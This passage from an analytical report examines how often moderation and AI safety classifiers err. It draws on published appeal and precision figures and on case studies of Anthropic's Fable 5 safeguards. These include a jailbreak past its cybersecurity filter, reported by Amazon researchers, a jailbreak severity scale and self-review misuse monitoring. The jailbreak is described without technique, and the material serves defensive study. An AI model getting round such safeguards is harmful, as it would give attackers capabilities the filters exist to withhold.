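But the effort of appealing and the gain from it are rarely the same for everyone. A form that takes a person five minutes may take a language model a few seconds, so a professional abuser could spend less time on each appeal than a student writing in a second language. Such a form deters casual abuse better than organised abuse. An operator can instead restrict people who keep sending clearly unfounded complaints, as EU rules require of online platforms. This keeps the first appeal easy for everyone, though an abuser with a supply of new accounts can keep filing first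 appeals.

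## What published appeal and error figures show

To learn how often safety classifiers make mistakes, outsiders have to rely on what operators publish. Most publish only counts of actions and reversals, though a few now estimate their own error rates.

### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic reported 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

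| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The 10.6% overturn rate is a share of appeals received, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many it decided. If a backlog built up in early 2026, the rate among decided appeals was higher.

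Anthropic's bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but overturned bans grew almost 25-fold. If Anthropic had still overturned bans at the earlier rate of 3.3%, it would have overturned about 13,000 instead of 42,000.

One possible reason is that more of the bans were wrong. The odds that an appeal succeeds rose by a factor of 3.5, and by the formula given earlier, the odds that a ban was wrong would have risen by the same factor if nothing else had changed. The overturn rate would also have risen this much if wrongly banned users had become 3.5 times as likely to appeal, relative to rightly banned users. The steady number of appeals per ban doesn't rule this out, because more appeals from wrongly banned users could have offset fewer from rightly banned ones. Reviewers may also have become more generous. Granting about 1 in 13 of the appeals they used to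 reject would have raised the overturn rate by the same amount.

Anthropic (2025) listed only violations of its usage policy as a reason for bans, while Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. People whom the company wrongly placed in an unsupported country may find it easy to prove where they live, so their appeals could succeed unusually often. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 42,000 reversals involved a safety classifier.

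If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong, up from between 0.12% and 0.15% in the earlier periods. The total number of wrong bans depends on how many of the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned. It would be about 260,000 if wrongly banned users appealed five times as often as rightly banned ones, 1.2 million if both groups appealed equally often, and 3.7 million if wrongly banned users appealed a quarter as often.

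The series also leaves out blocked requests. If a classifier keeps sending a student's chemistry questions to a weaker model by mistake, the student still has an account, so the mistake doesn't appear in the table.

Apple's figures are similar to Anthropic's earlier ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* that the company reversed its decision in 8 of 370 account appeals, or 2.2%. This low rate could mean that Apple rarely closes an account by mistake or that its reviewers rarely change a decision.

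### How Meta counts wrong removals

Meta estimates how many of its removals on Facebook and Instagram were mistakes by auditing a sample of them. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label each sampled item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta gives precision as a range to allow for sampling error.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company turns these percentages into a count. It measures precision separately for each type of harm and then calculates

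false positive volume = sum over harm types of [removals × (1 − precision)].

Suppose a platform removes a lot of spam and a much smaller number of violent threats:

| | Removals | Precision | Wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 million | 99% | 3 million |
| Violent threats | 5 million | 80% | 1 million |
| Both | 305 million | 98.7% | 4 million |

Someone who applied the overall precision of 98.7% to the threats would expect about 66,000 wrong removals, when there were a million.

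Overall precision is also a poor warning signal. If precision on threats fell from 80% to 60%, wrong removals for threats would double, but overall precision would fall only to 98.4%. It would also fall to 98.4% if the amount of spam halved and neither classifier changed.

Weighting each type by its volume also keeps uneven sampling from distorting the total. Meta's method is much better than counting successful appeals, but it has gaps. When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader one, which could hide a bad classifier for a rare harm, as in the example. The measurement also covers most but not all of the company's enforcement.

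It also counts pieces of content, so it is a poor measure of account bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple in Portugal who lost the Facebook and Instagram accounts they used to teach English, which had nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal and told them they could not ask for another review. The main harm was the loss of their business, regardless of how many posts they had.

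### Meta's latest results

Meta first published worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the third quarter of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

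Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted. That percentage would stay low even if a much larger share of removals were wrong, because Meta removes less than 1% of all content.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the most recent figures, with precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. Averages over long periods can also miss short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief part of late 2025, though the company described its mistake rate for the quarter as otherwise consistent.

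Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises interviews in which Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the company's newer AI moderation systems often miss nuance and remove permitted posts, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since an average improvement can hide worse results in some languages. Meta also didn't give the human error rate, so the 13% figure doesn't show how often the systems are wrong. If people were wrong 10% of the time, for example, the systems would be wrong 8.7% of the time.

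### Meta's decision to remove less

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus its automated enforcement on illegal content and serious violations. For less serious violations, it would rely more on someone reporting the content first. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to mistaken removals. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of items a day and estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, 10% to 20% of those removals may have been mistakes.

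The company audited its automated systems and switched off those with too many errors while it worked on them. It added signals to other classifiers, raised thresholds, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

By Meta's count, its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly. This is a large improvement for people whose posts would otherwise have been removed, but as the digital rights group SMEX argues, it doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's classifiers became more accurate. If a platform removes half as much and its precision stays the same, its mistakes also fall by half.

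Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and that removals for hateful content were the lowest since 2018. Those counts are worldwide, while the reduction in mistakes is for the United States. Comparing precision before and after would help settle the question, but the figures may not cover the same removals. Meta's estimate for December 2024, which implies precision of 80% to 90%, leaves out large spam attacks, and Meta doesn't mention any such exclusion for the later figures.

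Meta tracks missed harm through prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. It reported little change for most types of harm. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
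| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled over the period, but nobody can tell how much of the increase the January decision caused. Meta changed its labelling in the third quarter of 2025, and in March 2026 it announced that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence. The clearest evidence of harm is from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta itself attributed a rise in violent content to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. It then took steps to limit the rise.

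The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change when it analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that abusive comments tripled after the change. Ynetnews reports in *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* that threats of physical violence rose fourfold, and that the study covered 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats for six months before and six months after the change.

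The increase is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the policy change caused it. A new president took office just as Meta changed its policy, and the researchers had no comparison group on a platform that kept its old rules. Language models labelled the comments with about 79% accuracy, so many labels were wrong, although steady labelling errors alone would not produce a tripling. The study is also compatible with Meta's nearly flat averages, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Abuse in those comments could triple without noticeably changing an average over all views.

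### Error rates in EU reports

Large platforms also have to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. For the second half of 2025, they used a common template for the first time. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
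|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported 100% accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent, while catching only about half of the harmful items. If YouTube's three figures all describe the same items, about 1.1% of those items were harmful, and a classifier that flagged nothing would also have been right 98.9% of the time.

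YouTube probably defined or calculated recall in an unusual way, because the 0.15% it reported implies an implausible number of harmful items. It reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative in six months. If all of them were automated and 86.4% were correct, a recall of 0.15% would mean there were 17 billion harmful items in that period.

Companies' other figures don't match the template either. Facebook's EU precision implies that 4% of automated removals were wrong, while by Meta's worldwide estimate for part of the same period, the share could be nearly 10%. The two are compatible because the worldwide figure includes decisions by human reviewers and other regions, but a company that quoted only the EU figure would look much more accurate. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the template existed. The 91.8% it reported six months later probably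 reflects a new definition more than worse moderation.

Results by language would be more useful than these totals to an operator deciding what to fix. The template requires them for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered every one. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and country figures can't show whether a classifier does badly on a language spoken in several countries.

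Even the number of actions is uncertain. Platforms report their total actions and also send a record of each one to a public EU database, so the two totals should roughly agree. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, TikTok reported 259 million but sent records of 169 million. LinkedIn reported 4 million and sent about 150,000. The same number of wrong removals would give an error rate about 27 times as high if divided by LinkedIn's smaller total instead of its larger one. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) brought platforms and regulators together on December 2 to discuss both sources.

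These figures can still give a sense of scale if used carefully. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automation. If the earlier precision of 97.6% still held, automated systems wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads.

### Complaints to platforms

The EU reports also count users' complaints. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates that very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they published outcomes in the second half of 2025. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 30% for 165 million appealed decisions over a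 longer period.

The analysis calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the reports to a self-assessed error rate. Reported precision is closer, because it is a share of the system's actions rather than of complaints. The two measures can rank platforms differently. YouTube reversed 9.6% of complaints and TikTok reversed 46.2%, but YouTube reported lower precision, at 86.4% compared with TikTok's 97.6%.

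One reason may be that the platforms receive different complaints. YouTube restricted users about 1.5 million times for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints, which was over 90% of all such restrictions. If YouTube does receive that many unfounded complaints, they would lower its reversal rate. But a platform that judged complaints too harshly would also have a low reversal rate and many restrictions. Reversal rates are higher on shopping sites. The fashion retailer SHEIN, for example, reversed its original decision in 93.5% of the complaints it decided. This may reflect sellers supplying missing documents more than classifier errors.

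Dividing reversals by removals gives a more useful number. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* lists 175.3 million videos removed and 8.4 million reinstated worldwide. If all the reinstated videos were wrongly removed in that quarter, at least 4.8% of removals were wrong, so precision was at most 95.2%. TikTok's EU figure of 97.6% could hold worldwide only if about half of the reinstatements had another explanation, such as a policy change or a removal from an earlier quarter.

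### Disputes outside the platform

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5% went against the platform. The European Commission reported that 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok went against the platform in the first half of that year.

Much of the difference probably comes from default decisions, which are made when a platform fails to respond. Appeals Centre Europe made thousands of these in an overlapping period, and TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* confirms that the centre's headline rate included them from the start. If the 85.5% includes them too, it partly measures how often platforms failed to respond.

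Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned about three-quarters of decisions, compared with 59% in the year to March 2026. The platforms did not necessarily get worse, because the mix of disputes changed. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that fraud and scams were now the largest group of eligible disputes. In 86% of those cases, the platform had left up content that broke the rules.

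The centre's overall rate therefore combines missed harms with false positives. An operator that raised its thresholds in response would miss more scams.

The centre's decisions provide almost no information about account bans. Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive, writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that it received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions in the year to March 2026. In fewer than 150 of them, it had obtained the relevant content and made a decision based on it. For each suspension, the centre asks for the last piece of content that the platform acted on, but platforms usually can't or won't supply it.

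### Which figures could guide an update

The most useful published measures come from random samples and cover one type of harm or one language at a time:

| Measure | Divides by | Use in an update |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by harm type | All actions for that harm | Find the classifiers that most often act wrongly |
| False positive volume by harm type | Nothing; it is a count | Find where a fix would help the most people |
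| Prevalence by harm type | All views | Check whether harm rose after a change |
| Recall by language | All harmful items in that language | Find neglected languages, if the operator explains how it counted the misses |
| Reversals per action | All actions | Set a minimum for the share of wrong actions, if reversals for other reasons are left out |
| Overturn rate | Appeals or disputes | Prompt an investigation, but not a threshold change |
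| Overall accuracy | All decisions | None |

By this standard, Anthropic's series can raise questions about its bans but can't show whether any classifier should be stricter or more lenient. Meta's audits can show this, and the company acted on such evidence when it switched off its least accurate systems.

An outsider can't tell even from Meta's figures whether the January 2025 change was worthwhile. That requires comparing the wrong removals the change avoids with the additional harmful items it leaves up, but Meta publishes wrong removals as a number of posts and harmful content as a share of views. A post that a million people saw counts as one wrong removal, but as a million views if it was harmful and stayed up. An operator choosing a threshold also needs to know how many items near it are harmful, and none of these companies publishes error rates by score.

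## Case reports: filters changed after complaints and after a reported miss

Published totals seldom show why an operator changed a classifier or what the change cost. Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic released in June 2026, gives a closer view, because the company changed its safeguards four times in three months and explained each change. This is what it published about the two kinds of mistake:

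| Date | Change | False positives | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 | Made a hidden safeguard visible | More expected, no figure | No figure |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier after a reported miss | More in routine coding, no figure | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |
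| September 1 | New cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer in one product | Flags all or nearly all harmful examples in a company test |

### Complaints before Fable 5

Users were already unhappy with Anthropic's filters in April 2026, when the company's newest model was Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* says that complaints about the coding tool Claude Code had risen sharply since October 2025 on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. In April, users filed more than 30 reports about blocks on apparently harmless content.

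Thirty reports from a developers' site suggest several different faults, though they can't show how often the classifier was wrong. Users said the model refused to process prompts in Russian, which could be a language problem that wouldn't show up in an overall error rate. The classifier also flagged teaching material for a cybersecurity lab, so either the classifier or its policy was too broad. Other users had an approved exemption for security work, but the system didn't recognise it when they connected through their own software, a fault that retraining the classifier would not fix.

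### A deliberately strict launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A small group of security partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. The classifiers flagged most biology and chemistry requests, harmful or not.

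Anthropic reported that the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. The average can be this low even if the model is nearly useless to some people. For example, if 3% of sessions concerned biology and all of them ended with the weaker model, the average could still be below 5%. Two security researchers quoted by SC Media described a similar experience. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post if it had some connection to security, and Matt Suiche said that asking for "secure code" was enough. These are only two accounts, but they fit Anthropic's description of the filters as stricter than ideal.

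Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That is a reasonable argument for people who never ask about biology or security. The interruptions mostly hurt people who do, though they eventually hurt Anthropic too. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

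The company keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so reviewers can sample blocked requests whether or not anyone has complained.

### The safety margin

Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a safety margin. The idea follows from the cost rule for thresholds. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published four categories and what it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to do with each:

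| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other available models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from some blocks in the margin |

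The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may unlock only requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful. With a narrower margin, the same jailbreak could unlock dangerous requests.

However, a margin makes appeals harder to interpret. Suppose Fable 5 blocks a student's debugging request and the student complains. The student is right that the request was harmless, but the classifier worked as Anthropic designed it. If reviewers recorded every such complaint as a classifier error and added it to the training data, the margin would shrink without anyone deciding to shrink it. An operator could avoid this by giving these cases their own reason code. It could then count them to gauge how often the margin blocks harmless requests, and adjust the margin deliberately.

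### Making a hidden safeguard visible

When one of Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about building cutting-edge AI models, it made the model's answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and safety tests, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Critics objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called the hidden limits "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called them "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research while weakening it for competitors. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* distinguishes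 the hidden limits from the visible filters, which it describes as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated aims.

By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could have a narrower target, so it could release it quickly "with very few false positives". Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers' software would receive a reason for the refusal. In the rest of the statement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic admitted that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a changelog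 entry from June 11 about the revised description.

Making the safeguard visible therefore had a real drawback, though Anthropic never published how large it was. But users could not have tested the claim of "very few false positives" while the safeguard was hidden. Someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a classifier weakened it or the model did badly, so almost nobody could have reported a false positive. The 0.03% figure doesn't confirm the claim either, because all of those requests, 300 in every million, could have been mistakes.

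Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. That objection is to the policy, so improving the classifier would not resolve it.

### A report of a way past the filter

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to respond to a miss by its cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around them and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access for foreign nationals and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

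Anthropic then tested whether the technique had unlocked capabilities that other models lacked. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

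The 99% figure is recall on a single technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles altered versions of that technique, which were harder to stop in the rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Even a small increase could matter because coding is so common. If 400,000 of a million requests were routine coding and the new classifier wrongly flagged another 0.5% of them, it would add 2,000 false positives, doubling the total in the million-request example. By Anthropic's account, the benefit was protection against a technique that gave attackers only what they could get from weaker models.

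The tradeoff looks poor if the classifier was meant only to prevent the harm in Amazon's report. But Anthropic developed it while working with the government to restore access, so the company had a strong reason to block the reported behaviour almost completely, even if that meant many false positives. An operator under such pressure can still treat the fix as temporary and record how many harmless requests it blocks.

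### Deciding how fast to respond

Without an agreed way to judge severity, a company and a government can react very differently to the same report. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started work on a shared scale. The early draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores for four things:

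- **Capability gain:** how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the report gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if no quick fix exists or if the technique is worse when combined with another open problem.

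Capability gain depends on when the report arrives. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it before any other tool could, that jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

For the most severe reports, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and has opened a programme on the bug-bounty site HackerOne for outside researchers.

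On this scale, the Amazon report would probably have scored CJS-0 or close to it, since weaker models could do the same things. Yet it led to the longest interruption in Fable 5's history. A shared scale might have prevented this, but only if the government had accepted Anthropic's tests of the other models. An independent score would be more credible, because the company that has to fix a jailbreak has an interest in rating it as minor. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong, but that assessment doesn't rate the jailbreak's severity.

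The draft also does not account for how a fix would affect harmless requests. Two reports with the same level could warrant different responses if blocking one technique would affect ten harmless requests a day and blocking the other would affect ten thousand. An operator would have to estimate this effect separately, for instance with a shadow test of the proposed classifier.

### Rewriting the biology rules

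The largest published reduction in blocks came on August 7. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, describing permitted uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally acted on harmful and dual-use research.

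In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than students and patients.

If the update released only requests that the new rules permit, at least 85% of the original fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's August standard, and the first classifier's precision was at most about 15%. Such low precision isn't surprising, since Anthropic had intentionally blocked nearly all of biology.

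Fewer fallbacks don't necessarily mean a more accurate classifier. Suppose the original classifier rerouted 10,000 biology requests in some period, 500 of which the new rules would also reroute. Two very different updates could both produce an 85% reduction:

| | Before | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correct fallbacks | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong fallbacks | 9,500 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
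| Precision | 5% | 33% | 20% |
| New misses | | 0 | 200 |

Users would notice almost no difference between the two updates. Update B quadruples precision, but it lets through 40% of the requests that the classifier used to catch. Only a measurement of recall could distinguish the updates, and the August announcement offers only a general assurance that the classifier still triggers on harmful content. Anthropic had good reason to avoid an outcome like B, because it had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, but outsiders can't verify that it succeeded.

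It's also unclear how much the complaints contributed to the change. Anthropic had said at launch that it would narrow the biology filter as soon as possible, and it doesn't describe using appeals as training data. The case is good evidence that clearer rules and retraining can remove many unnecessary blocks, but weaker evidence that complaints caused the change or showed what to fix.

### Fewer cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.1

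Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. MacRumors (2026) reports that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, while Axios describes roughly 60% fewer "interventions" per session for some users. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks. Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That figure probably refers to the August improvement, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model's biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

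Part of the reduction in cybersecurity blocks came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks this search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have without the source. The change would have reduced blocks even if the classifier had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't publish what share of the earlier blocks concerned source code.

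The classifier apparently improved on other work. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 did. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

Unlike the August announcement, the system card includes a test of recall. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity examples, meaning they flag essentially all of them. A large loss of recall on that kind of request would have shown up in this test. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a near-perfect score on known cases doesn't show how well the classifiers handle disguised ones.

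Adversarial tests fill some of that gap. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, though with a sample of 100 the true rate for harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits and never produced a working one with Fable 5.1 alone, but it succeeded in four sessions with the help of a less capable model. These results make it fairly likely that the September update reduced false positives without a large increase in misses. There is no comparable public evidence for the biology update.

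### Looking for misses nobody reported

Anthropic received the Amazon report because researchers were looking for weaknesses. To find misuse that nobody reports, Anthropic also has Claude review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each response. Claude then states whether the conversation involves potential harm, what kind, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it.

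On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both classifiers missed. At the same rates, the method would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the million-request example, along with 9,990 permitted ones. Its precision would be about 7%, which is far too low for blocking, but the method could be useful for choosing what people review. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and that it has helped improve the company's other classifiers.

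### Exemptions for verified professionals

Anthropic, like OpenAI, exempts some verified professionals from parts of its public filter instead of loosening it for everyone. Anthropic continued this approach in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Fable 5.2 keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations with legitimate work in either field can apply for access to Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes.

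The cybersecurity programme has had three levels since October: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants describe their work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. The company aims to reply within seven business days. It reviews applications for the highest level with the US government, and it can narrow or withdraw access later. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

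Some levels require more than legitimate work. Independent researchers can get only the Defense level. Anthropic may turn down an organisation if it cannot verify what the organisation does, or if a government could force the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

Exemptions also change the feedback an operator receives. Security professionals are probably among the people most likely to run into the filter and to write detailed complaints about it. Once they are exempt they stop complaining, so complaints may fall even if the public classifier hasn't changed. An operator should not count that fall as an improvement in the classifier.

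The exempt accounts provide new information because the operator can see what happens when it allows requests it would normally block. This is a safer version of Stripe's experiment, which let through a random share of suspicious payments. But vetted professionals are much less likely than the public to be attackers, so a type of request that proves harmless when they make it may still be dangerous to allow for everyone.

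### Meta's breast-cancer posts

Appeals led to a more specific fix at Meta. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted pictures showing symptoms of breast cancer as part of an awareness campaign. Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, but an automated system removed the post. The system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese.

The user appealed to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. Meta restored the post after the board selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board still issued a ruling in January 2021. It recommended that Meta get better at detecting text on images, tell users when automation had removed their content, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals.

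Meta later improved its detection of text on images and added a classifier for health content. When these recognised a breast-cancer context, the system could send a post to a human reviewer instead of removing it automatically. In one 30-day period in 2023, it sent reviewers a few thousand posts that it would previously have removed.

A single appeal therefore revealed a fault that affected many people who had never taken a case to the board, and restoring only that post would have left the fault in place. Sending the posts to reviewers was safer than exempting every image that contained the words "breast cancer", because people posting pornography could have added those words to their images. Reviewers may still have removed some of the posts, so the number sent for review is not a count of corrected mistakes.

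### A threat that the classifier caught

The last case is a miss that retraining could not have prevented. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous year. The company had banned the account in June 2025 over content about violence. It had considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not meet its standard for doing so, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

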